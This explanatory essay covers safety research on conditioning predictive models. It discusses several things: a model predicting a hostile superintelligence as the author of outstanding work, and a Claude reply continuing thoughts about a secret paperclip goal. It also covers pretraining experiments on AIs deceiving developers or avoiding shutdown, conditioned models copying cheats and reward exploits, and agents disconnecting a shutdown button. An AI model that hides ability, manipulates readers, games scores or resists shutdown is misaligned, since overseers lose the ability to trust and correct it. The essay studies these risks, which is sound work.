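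Maia-2 is therefore a real but modest example of Yudkowsky's actress, because it can predict a weak player's mistakes while retaining information that a stronger player would use. A language model that writes a mediocre essay because the prompt suggests a mediocre author might likewise retain information that a better author would use.

The experiment doesn't show that Maia-2 has any ability beyond its highest setting. The team selected positions in which the model already finds the best move when asked to play at 2000 or above, so the retrained layer couldn't have found a better one. Asking for a low rating can hide ability that the model shows when asked for a higher one, but this experiment couldn't test whether asking for a rating above any in the data would bring out more.

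### Telling a language model that it is an expert

The everyday version of this proposal is to begin a prompt by telling an assistant that it is an expert in some field. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every version of such a persona it tested lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The shortest version lowered it least, to 68.0% overall.

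Results were mixed on MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers on a ten-point scale:

| Type of question | Change with an expert persona |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from a text | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Long personas also helped with writing, role-play and reasoning, so they improved five of the eight categories in all. The paper's explanation is that recalling facts and solving problems depend on abilities from pretraining, and extra instructions can interfere with those abilities. The effect also varied with the model, the task and the persona's position in the prompt.

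Another possible explanation is that the persona carries little information about quality, since a great deal of poor text also claims to be written by an expert. In AlphaCode's training data, by contrast, the "CORRECT SOLUTION" line appeared only above programs that passed their tests. A model can learn to write differently after a label that tracks quality in its training data, but it may not do so after an unsupported claim of expertise.

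The persona results are only weak evidence about the larger proposal. A short instruction to an assistant is a much cruder prompt than a document with a date, a source and signed reviews. The tests also use questions whose answers people already know, so they can't show whether a prompt can get a model to produce work that no person could.

### Models that have had further training

Most people now use assistants that developers have trained further after pretraining, using examples of good answers, human ratings, and often problems with checkable solutions. A prompt to such a model works mainly as an instruction, which removes some of the obstacles above. A user who asks for a proof usually gets an attempt at one, without having to describe a world in which somebody wrote it. Better prompts also help less, because developers have already trained the model to give good answers by default.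 One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that, by 2024, what a model trained only to predict human text could do had become an academic question.

Hubinger and colleagues consider two possible effects of further training. It may only select part of what the base model could already predict, so that an assistant is still a predictive model with a built-in prompt. Or it may turn the model into something else, such as an agent that pursues goals. In early 2023, they guessed that further training mostly brought out existing abilities. The disagreement described earlier between Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team is partly about whether this is still true after long reinforcement learning.

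Step-by-step reasoning, which many assistants now do before they answer, can also be explained in terms of prediction. According to Hubinger and colleagues, it makes the text more likely to have come from a good reasoner, and it divides a hard prediction into easier ones, which gives the model more computation to work with. The extra computation can add ability that changing the predicted author could not. Search played a similar role for the chess model Allie.

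Describing a human author in the prompt also conflicts with what people want from an assistant, because a model that accurately predicts a helpful human will say it is human when a user asks whether it is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model predict a person pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answer, but they note that either fix requires a stranger prompt.

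For safety, it matters more whether an assistant is still a predictive model. A carefully chosen prompt offers protection only if the model responds by predicting the author the prompt describes. Hubinger and colleagues write that if further training has produced a model that no longer works this way, none of their methods for keeping it safe would apply.

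## When the likeliest author of excellent work is another AI

A prompt that describes outstanding work may lead a model to predict an AI author instead of a brilliant human one. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a central danger of conditioning because they expect human writing to be fairly safe to read but don't have the same confidence in AI writing. The danger grows as requests become more ambitious, so it is greatest for requests that might produce work better than the best human's.

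### How quality points to an AI

In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game implied exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a program. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields as AI improves.

Suppose that ten million authors write one document each, and that 1% of them are AIs. A human produces excellent work once in 100,000 attempts, and an AI once in 100. The 100,000 AIs then produce 1,000 excellent documents, while the 9.9 million humans produce 99. The probability that an AI wrote a given excellent document is

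$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{excellent}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.91.$$

AIs would write 9% of the excellent documents if one author in 10,000 were an AI, and 99.9% if half were. Putting a person's name in the prompt may not help much, since people publish AI writing under their own names. If half of the AIs' excellent documents carry a human name, AIs wrote 500 of the 599 excellent documents with human names, or 83%.

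Hubinger and colleagues saw a possible early sign of this in a version of GPT-3.5. Given only the title "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse, then credited the article to "an AI writer". When they prompted it for the author before the article instead, it wrote "Sophia". The model may have treated its own text as evidence of an AI author, but they point out that its further training could also have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

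### Why a weak model could still be dangerous

Most AI writing today is harmless, but writing by a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that works against them, could be dangerous. If a prompt introduces a full solution to the alignment problem, one explanation is that such an AI wrote the solution to manipulate its readers. A model that assigns this explanation the highest probability will output its prediction of that manipulative document.

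That guess can do harm even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat. The training text doesn't need to include anything by a superintelligence either, as long as the model can represent the possibility that a deceptive one exists.

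A weak model's imitation would probably be clumsy, but people who ask for the solution to an open problem may still be unable to recognize a subtly wrong answer.

This also limits how much the approach can reduce the overall risk from AI. Asking a model to predict future research is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in the future. The more likely they are, the more people need the research, but the more dangerous the predictions become. Hubinger and colleagues therefore look for prompts that lead the model to predict a safer world than the real one.

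### The floor under improbable requests

Suppose the model gives a probability $q$ to the possibility that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret. Suppose also that this AI could fake any evidence a prompt might describe, and would do so. If $h$ is the probability that the evidence would appear without such an AI, then

$$P(\text{hidden AI} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,h}.$$

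With $q$ at one in 10,000, the result depends on how improbable the request is:

| Chance of the evidence without a hidden AI | Probability that a hidden AI is behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Once the evidence is less probable than the hidden AI, the hidden AI becomes the better explanation. More detail in the prompt can't bring the probability below $q$, because an AI that can fake anything fits every description.

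The value of $q$ comes from the model, so the user may not know it. Hubinger and colleagues think it could be quite high by the time a model this capable exists, if only because nobody can be sure what other laboratories have built. The model may also assign an event in the prompt a much lower probability than the user does, which would put a seemingly reasonable request below the floor.

The weakest step is the assumption that the hidden AI would fake this particular evidence. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could work out what prompts people would use and arrange the world to match. They accept that the floor drops if the faking isn't certain. If the AI had a 1% chance of faking the evidence, the floor in the example would fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

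They also mention a less alarming possibility, that a model given surprisingly good research might infer that the whole field is further along than it really is. That would make the research less improbable, and the model's explanation for it wouldn't need to be as strange.

### Describing a world with few AIs

An obvious remedy is to describe a world in which nobody is likely to have built a powerful AI. The prompt could cover only the next few months, or it could describe a collapse in AI investment, a severe solar flare, or a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues' most extreme suggestion is a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work for many years. The event has to be reasonably probable and bad for AI development, but it doesn't have to be desirable.

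These conditions can backfire. A short deadline gives human researchers less time to make a breakthrough, so an AI becomes a more likely source. Each added disaster also brings the scene's probability closer to the floor. And a disaster next year doesn't rule out an AI that already exists and could fake the news reports.

The prompt could instead describe a world whose AIs are probably safe, perhaps because every major laboratory has adopted a better way to build them. But the user would have to know which method is better, and could then build an AI that way. A prompt can still describe more cooperation and testing than the real world has. Hubinger and colleagues see this mainly as a backup in case the model predicts an AI author anyway.

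### Predicting the past

A model trained only on text from before AI became powerful should assign a lower probability to a hidden superintelligence, which lowers the floor. But it has less text to learn from, and users can ask it only about the period between the end of its data and the present.

Developers could also train a model on recent text and prompt it to describe a past that differs from the historical record. The training data would then contradict the prompt, so the model might treat the prompt as fiction, or as a sign that something had manipulated the past. In either case, the model might also condition on its own existence, which would shift its predictions toward pasts that lead to its creation.

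*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model that shows some of the practical problems, though the team built it to study how language models generalize, not as a safety measure. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The team filtered out documents that seemed to be newer, but the model still picked up information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. They explain that later facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

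The model also does worse on standard tests than a twin trained on modern web text with the same amount of computation. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes about half the gap. After seeing example computer programs, the old-text model could write a few correct new ones, but these were all single lines or small changes to the examples.

Results from a 1930 cut-off probably overstate how much a cut-off harms a model, because every document had to be transcribed from paper. In the team's experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. A cut-off around 2020 would allow far more text that was digital from the start.

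Further training can also bring AI influence back. To make talkie better at following instructions, Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers. They acknowledge that this inevitably gives talkie some modern habits. After this training, a smaller version answered in the style of online list articles.

### Removing AI writing from the training text

Developers could keep recent human text if they filtered out AI writing. The training data would then describe AIs but contain nothing written by one, so the model might learn that the text it has to predict never comes from an AI.

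Hubinger and colleagues raise three objections to filtering AI-written text out of the training data. The filter has to work almost perfectly, because any AI text that gets through contradicts the pattern the model is supposed to learn. Nobody knows how to control what a model infers about how its data was collected. And a hostile AI could get around the filter by persuading people to write what it wants.

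The amount of AI writing online makes the first objection more serious. Graphite, a search-marketing company, estimates that AI was the main author of 35.9% of new online articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.9% in early 2026. The share has stayed near half since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite ran three detection programs on a random sample of 55,400 English-language pages, and many articles now mix human and AI writing. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language web pages and warns that such tools sometimes misclassify both human and AI writing.

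For a recent web article, an AI author may already be as likely as a human one before accounting for quality. The share could be very different for research papers, which these figures don't cover separately. The figures also provide no evidence about hostile superintelligence, since ordinary assistants could have written all of the AI text. They support the chess argument much more than the floor argument.

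### Splitting up the work and asking for less

The small parallel requests that forum writers suggested can each stay well above the floor, but only if the answers don't go back into later prompts. Suppose that each instalment of research has a 1% chance of appearing by innocent means. The chance is then one in 10,000 for a prompt that contains two instalments, and one in a million for a prompt that contains three. In the earlier example, the probability of a hidden AI is 1% with one instalment, 50% with two and 99% with three.

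Separate requests avoid this compounding, but each one is another chance of a bad result. At a 1% risk each, 100 independent requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one answer from a predicted hostile AI. The risk grows more slowly if their outcomes are correlated. For example, repeated sampling adds little risk if the model already assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to hostile AIs existing in the worlds described.

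The last remedy is to ask for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that asking for work beyond the model's ability makes it more likely to predict an AI author, without improving the output. They expect even careful prompts to be safe only up to the max-human ceiling.

They also describe dangers that don't depend on a hostile author. If a model takes account of its own influence, it might favour self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of falling share prices that causes people to sell. This could push the world toward whatever is easiest to predict. They again propose describing a world without powerful AIs as the remedy.

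A model might also assign some probability to its training data coming from a simulation, in which case whoever runs the simulation could influence its predictions. Improbable prompts raise this probability, and better prompts can't eliminate it, because anything they describe could also happen in a simulation.

### Whether real models infer authors this way

All of this assumes that a model weighs possible authors and histories against each other. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might instead be, for example, a loose collection of rules of thumb. They also expect a model's simulation of the world to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events only roughly.

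Apart from the computation required, sceptics on the forums questioned whether a model would simulate a world at all. One pointed out that the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A language model might similarly go straight from a title to the kind of text that usually follows it. People also disagreed about what an improbable prompt implies. One commenter expected a hidden AI to be the most likely explanation for a very strange future. The proposal's writer asked why a model trained on vast amounts of ordinary text should give that explanation a higher probability than people doing something odd.

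These doubts weaken the floor argument more than the chess argument. The chess argument only requires a model to link excellent work with AI authors, which it can do by learning which kinds of text tend to come from AIs. The floor argument requires the model to give weight to the possibility of an AI that leaves no visible trace and fakes its evidence, which is a much more elaborate inference.

There is evidence that models infer something about authors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In one example, a model learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. This makes sense if the training led the model to place the author in the nineteenth century. The paper explains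 emergent misalignment the same way, since a person who slips insecure code into someone's program is more likely to be malicious in general.

In another example, Marks and colleagues started a reply for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal, so they attribute it to portrayals of AI in the pretraining text. This is a single reply to a leading prompt, but it shows a model continuing a suspicious AI character's thoughts as a fiction writer would.

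Some behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Few human or fictional characters would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be true, but the same explanation could cover almost any odd answer, which makes the theory hard to test. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the assistant character accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour.

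### Which AI character a model predicts

The models behind the assistants that most people use learn early in further training that the assistant is an AI, so they no longer have to infer this from the quality of the work. Human characters still influence the assistant somewhat, as when it refers to "our ancestors". But the kind of AI the model portrays now matters more, and the pretraining text may affect that.

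Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

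The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions. A second set tested whether the effect carried over to situations that the documents had not targeted:

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, targeted situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
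| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the other situations. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show a strong tendency to behave badly.

Part of the difference remained after further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model that had seen extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

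The researchers acknowledge that their models are small, that their questions are much simpler than real tasks, and that they could afford only one training run per condition. They also didn't test the long reinforcement learning that laboratories now use. Still, the results suggest a more practical version of one of Hubinger and colleagues' remedies. Developers can add examples of safe AIs to the training text instead of writing a prompt about a world with safe AIs. This doesn't require making each request less probable, and in these tests it lowered average performance on general ability by only two to four percentage points.

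The experiment doesn't test what happens as requests become more ambitious. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts Hubinger's 2025 warning that misaligned characters may become a much worse problem once models see themselves as superhuman AIs, because pretraining text portrays such AIs far more negatively. Examples of well-behaved assistants might not change how a model portrays a superintelligence. To find out, researchers would have to ask for better and better work and check whether the predicted author becomes less trustworthy as the work improves.

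## Whether conditioning on success is itself outcome optimization

Conditioning on success is a form of outcome optimization, but its strength is limited by how rare success is. A perfectly trained model conditioned on success behaves exactly like the best policy in a particular reinforcement learning problem that rewards success and penalizes any change from the original behaviour. If one run in ten succeeds, conditioning can make a rare harm at most ten times as common, but if only one in a million succeeds, it could turn a very rare harm into the usual result.

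### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Several methods described earlier use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of a run or text $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is the new one, the divergence is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

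It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often look for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring text, over and over. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

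With the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Working out the divergence between any policy $\pi$ and this one gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and a divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

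If the reward is zero for success and minus infinity for failure, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. The best policy then drops the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions, exactly as conditioning on success does.

With a milder reward, the best policy still approaches the conditioned policy as $\beta$ approaches zero. Suppose 1% of runs originally succeed and a success earns one point. The best policy then succeeds 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$.

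Korbak and his co-authors conclude that this kind of fine-tuning is less like reinforcement learning than it looks. They describe it as Bayesian inference, with the reward as the evidence used to update the model. On this view, choosing a target distribution is separate from reaching it. A developer can reach the same target by fine-tuning the model or by generating many texts and discarding the bad ones. Luo and colleagues' praise-conditioned models are another example.

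The argument makes penalized reinforcement learning look safer and conditioning look less safe. If a score is flawed, both methods have the same flawed target. They can still miss it in different ways, because the reinforcement learner learns by trial and error and the imitator learns from a fixed dataset.

The equivalence is exact for text because the choice of each word fully determines the resulting text. In a game of chance, the equivalence isn't exact, because reweighting whole runs also favors runs with lucky events that no policy can control.

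### Asking for the top fraction

Requesting a top-1% result produces the same behaviour as running the original policy many times and keeping only the best 1% of runs. Statisticians call this *rejection sampling*. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed deliberately building agents this way and called them *quantilizers*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an agent told to make money on the stock market. The agent might cause a crash because nobody told it that crashes matter.

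A quantilizer samples at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution. Taylor's version ranks actions by their expected results, whereas plain return-conditioning ranks recorded runs by their actual results. In the second small game described earlier, one player in ten chose the good action. A quantilizer set to the top 10% would always choose it, but a return-conditioned network given a target of 1 point chooses it only half the time. ESPER removes most of this difference by labelling each run with an average result. Choosing a high ESPER label is therefore also outcome optimization, and about as strong as a quantilizer's.

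If $p$ is the probability of the requested result $E$, then for any harm $H$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{p} \le \frac{P(H)}{p}.$$

Every run that meets the request becomes $1/p$ times as probable, so the divergence from the original policy is $\ln(1/p)$. For a harm that originally occurs in one run in 10,000, the limits are:

| Request | Divergence | Highest possible rate of harm |
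|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 | 1 in 10 |
| Top 0.01% | 9.2 | Every run |
| Top millionth | 13.8 | Every run |

These worst cases occur only if every harmful run earned the requested score. A harm that does not affect the score stays as rare as before, and one that lowers the score becomes rarer.

The same limit applies to average damage. If the recorded runs cause $1 of damage on average, the top 1% cause at most $100 on average. No method that guarantees this for every possible kind of damage can score higher than a quantilizer. If a method made some action more than $1/q$ times as probable, damage that came only from that action would break the guarantee. The highest-scoring method within this limit gives the top-scoring actions exactly $1/q$ times their original probability, which is what a quantilizer does.

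Weighting runs by $e^{r/\beta}$ has no such cap. Suppose an exploit occurs once in a million runs and scores 30 points, while all other runs score 10. With $\beta = 1$, the best penalized policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and uses it 99.8% of the time. A model conditioned on a top-1% result uses it at most once in 10,000 runs.

An operator can produce the exponential weighting with a decision transformer by sampling a target return $R$ with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{R}$ and requesting it. The forum writers who described this method in 2022 preferred to ask for a percentile because the exponential version seemed much more like an ordinary optimizer.

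The cap on harm also limits the benefit. Taking the best of 100 attempts gives roughly a top-1% result, and identifying that attempt takes less than seven bits of information. Identifying the best of a million takes 20 bits. One critic on the forums argued that a quantilizer is therefore about as capable as a perfect optimizer whose whole strategy has to fit into that many bits, and considered the idea a failure. That seems too harsh for tasks people already do fairly well, where the best of 100 attempts can be very useful. But this limit is a good reason to doubt that modest requests can go far beyond what people do.

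The guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides the true value of an action into a measured part and an unmeasured part. If the unmeasured part can only be harmful, and the demonstrators lose $k$ points to it on average, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$. But if the demonstrators sometimes do great harm and sometimes great good, and neither affects the score, selecting by score might keep the harm and lose the good. Carey proves that if the unmeasured part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

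### Requests repeated at each step

A request that covers a whole run applies the factor $1/p$ only once. At run time, the decision transformer conditions each step on what remains of a single total return, so in a game without chance, a perfect learner stays within a factor of $1/p$ for the whole run. If a separate request is made at each step, the factors multiply.

Suppose a sailing race has two stages, each scored from 0 to 1, and the recorded scores are spread evenly over that range. If the operator asks for a total in the top eighth, the boat must score at least 1.5 in total and averages 1.67. No way of sailing the race becomes more than eight times as probable as before. If the operator instead asks for a score in the top eighth in each stage, the average total rises to 1.875, but some ways of sailing the race become 64 times as probable. With ten stages, asking for the top eighth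 in each would make some ways about a billion times as probable.

This matters less if the harms at different steps add up. Each step's harm can then grow at most eightfold, so the total also grows at most eightfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to tasks with many steps, and shows that computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

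But some harms depend on the combination of steps. In an example from the forums, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the people it imitates buy half the time and sell half the time. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones, then runs the result as a program. Choosing to buy at a given minute only doubles that action's probability, but after a million minutes the choices could encode any million-bit program, including a dangerous AI.

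Quality labels on sentences work similarly. In the cycling forum described earlier, 80% of sentences were labelled "good", so asking for a good sentence multiplies the probability of any particular sentence by at most 1.25. If the labels of different sentences are independent, asking for 30 good sentences can make a particular 30-sentence reply up to about 800 times as probable.

### When some of the successes are cheats

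Cheating comes close to the worst case in the table above, because a cheat exists to produce a high score. Suppose that players cheat in one run in 10,000 and always reach the requested score when they do. If $h$ is the chance that an honest run reaches it, the share of successes that are cheats is

$$P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999\,h}.$$

| Honest runs that reach the score | Successes that are cheats |
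|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A perfect learner would cheat in the same proportions. Nobody has to search for the exploit or reward the network for using it. The operator only has to ask for something that honest players almost never achieve. (The hidden superintelligence discussed earlier follows the same arithmetic.)

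An operator can inspect the archive for cheats, which helps most with moderate requests. If one honest run in 1,000 succeeds, removing 90% of the cheats cuts their share of successful runs from 9% to 1%. If only one in a million succeeds, it cuts their share from 99% to 91%. Lowering the target, or splitting the task into parts that honest players can manage, has a larger effect.

Recordings of reinforcement learners may contain many exploits, because those programs practised until they found ways to score well. A return-conditioned model could then reproduce the exploits without any trial and error of its own.

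### Scores with very large errors

Scores can also be wrong by varying amounts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a run and $X$ is the error. When an operator asks for a very high score, the result depends on how quickly the chance of an error falls as its size grows. Errors are *light-tailed* if that chance falls at least exponentially, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly. With heavy-tailed errors, a single huge error is a much more likely explanation of an extreme score. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

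They prove two results about requests for a score above a threshold, both of which assume that the error is independent of the true value:

- If large errors become rare fast enough and there is no upper limit on true value, raising the threshold makes the average true value grow without limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a much lighter tail, the average true value eventually falls back to what it was with no request at all.

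For an example with numbers, let the true value follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One scorer's errors follow the same bell curve. Another's follow a heavy-tailed curve, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The average true value of the runs that earn each score is then:

| Score | True value with bell-curve errors | True value with heavy-tailed errors |
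|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a run that scores 100 is hardly better than an average run. It isn't worse either, because errors that are independent of the true value don't favor bad runs over good ones.

A KL penalty can fail more badly. Suppose that scores above 1,000 normally occur once in a million runs, and scores above a million once in a trillion. A policy that scored above 1,000 in 1% of its runs and behaved normally in the rest would raise the average score by at least about 10 points, with a divergence from the original policy of only about 0.08. If it instead scored above a million once in 100,000 runs, it would gain at least as much with a divergence of about 0.00015. Kwa and his co-authors prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any chosen average score while staying within any chosen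 divergence above zero.

This can't happen when conditioning on a threshold. A divergence of 0.08 corresponds to a threshold that 92% of runs already meet, and conditioning on it makes a score above 1,000 at most 1.09 times as likely. For the same divergence, then, a threshold limits rare extreme behaviour much better than a penalty does. This advantage is lost when the operator asks for a result that almost no run achieves.

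Output can also stay close to a predictive model without staying close to the people the model learned from. A model trained on a limited archive has to assign some probability to things it hasn't seen, since their absence may be an accident. Suppose people would never do something harmful, but the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000. All the limits above start from the model's figure, so a request that only one run in 100,000 satisfies could make that behaviour certain.

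Kwa and his co-authors also looked for heavy tails in two openly available *reward models*, networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then used an optimization algorithm to search for texts with extreme scores on one of the models. If a chatbot gave the best text they found in 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points, and its divergence would be 13.35. A request that about one answer in 630,000 satisfies would produce the same divergence but raise the score far more. This is encouraging, but the reward models were small, and the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts.

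The assumption that errors are independent of true value is probably wrong in practice. Kwa and his co-authors give an example in which a scorer is accurate about very good and very bad work but makes errors on ordinary work. These errors are light-tailed and average to zero, yet the highest scores go to ordinary work. They suspect that a link between error and true value explains why earlier experiments found that optimizing too hard against a reward model made the results worse.

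### The case for expecting normal behaviour

The 2022 forum proposals rely on an analogy with image generation. A program that adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers and ears. If a program learns what captioned pictures look like, it draws a normal cat when given the caption "cat". Similarly, the proposals argue, a conditioned imitator should look for a normal way to get a high score, while a reinforcement learner might find a bizarre one.

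An imitator also picks up habits that the score doesn't measure, so reward hacking, deception and resistance to shutdown should be rare if the people it learned from avoided them.

The forum writers described this as a sketch that justified experiments, and they listed several ways it could fail:

- An unfamiliar situation could lead to unfamiliar behaviour.
- The network may represent human behaviour in a way that people wouldn't expect, so a small change inside it could have strange effects.
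- Harmful behaviour may differ only slightly from useful behaviour, so it could appear suddenly.
- The network might develop goals of its own and hide them during training, which imitation does nothing to prevent.

The approach also needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if they do it badly. That may be possible for running a kitchen but is harder for managing a power grid.

The picture comparison works best for ordinary requests, as does the earlier argument about paperclips. A request for a lot of paperclips leads to a shop because people buy paperclips there. No shop could fill a request for a trillion, so the most likely continuation might be a joke, fiction, or a plan no sensible person would carry out.

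### Whether a conditioned agent would resist shutdown

Many goals are easier to reach if nobody can switch the agent off, which gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown. The forum post *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* argues that conditioned models might not learn to do so. ("Corrigible" here means willing to accept correction.) In its example, one player tries to score points, and another has a button that ends the first player's game. The first player can disconnect the button. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would learn to disconnect it as soon as possible.

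Suppose that players in the archive disconnect the button in 1% of games. When they leave it connected, someone presses it in 5% of games, which prevents the player from reaching the target. Players reach the target in 20% of uninterrupted games. The chance of success is therefore 20% with the button disconnected and 19% with it connected. A reinforcement learner that maximizes success would always disconnect it. A model conditioned on success would disconnect it only 1.05% of the time, because that is how often successful players did.

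Commenters pointed out that this depends on the request. If the game can end at any step, a very high score may be almost impossible to reach with the button connected. If one connected game in 100,000 reaches that score, compared with one disconnected game in five, a perfect learner asked for it would disconnect the button 99.5% of the time. One commenter concluded that these models will rarely act against rare threats but can learn to get past a bottleneck that blocks the requested result.

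The post's writer and a commenter disagreed about what would happen if no recorded player had ever disconnected the button. A model that learned the archive perfectly would never disconnect it. But the commenter thought a network that had seen how the button works might infer that a record score requires disconnecting it. The writer doubted this, because the model predicts what a successful player would do, and an action that players never take remains unlikely even if it would help. The writer also admitted being confused about how models generalize to such requests, and thought that experiments would have to settle the question.

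The writer suggested low-temperature sampling as a further safeguard. If the model chooses between two actions and one has a probability of 1%, squaring both probabilities and rescaling them cuts that action's probability to about 0.01%. But if the request has already made disconnecting the more likely action, low-temperature sampling makes it even more likely.

Another commenter asked where the recordings would come from. If they come from a reinforcement learner, it may already have learned to disconnect the button. If they come from random play, one round of conditioning won't produce a good player, and further rounds will gradually favour disconnecting. In the example above, each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 20/19. At that rate, the probability would take about 90 rounds to rise from 1% to 50%, but nothing in the loop stops it from rising.

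### Whether the model plans

The limits on harm assume that the network reproduces the archive's probabilities. A network could instead learn to predict good players by planning as they do, working out which actions lead to the requested return. The two kinds of network might behave identically on familiar requests. But given a request beyond the archive, the planner might find a new way to meet it, and the $1/p$ limit would no longer apply. In the forum example, a model predicts people by looking three steps ahead in a human-like picture of the world. A small internal change, from three steps to four, might lead to behaviour that looks odd to people.

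In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) examined the internals of a very small, one-layer decision transformer trained on runs generated by the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Its task was to reach a green square on a grid without hitting walls or moving obstacles. Reaching the square gave a reward of up to 1, and a collision gave −1. The model's only inputs were its current surroundings and the requested return.

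When conditioned on a return of 0.9, the agent avoided obstacles and went to the green square. At 0, it avoided both the obstacles and the square. At −1, it walked into obstacles and stayed away from the square. It avoided walls at all three levels, although hitting one would also have earned −1.

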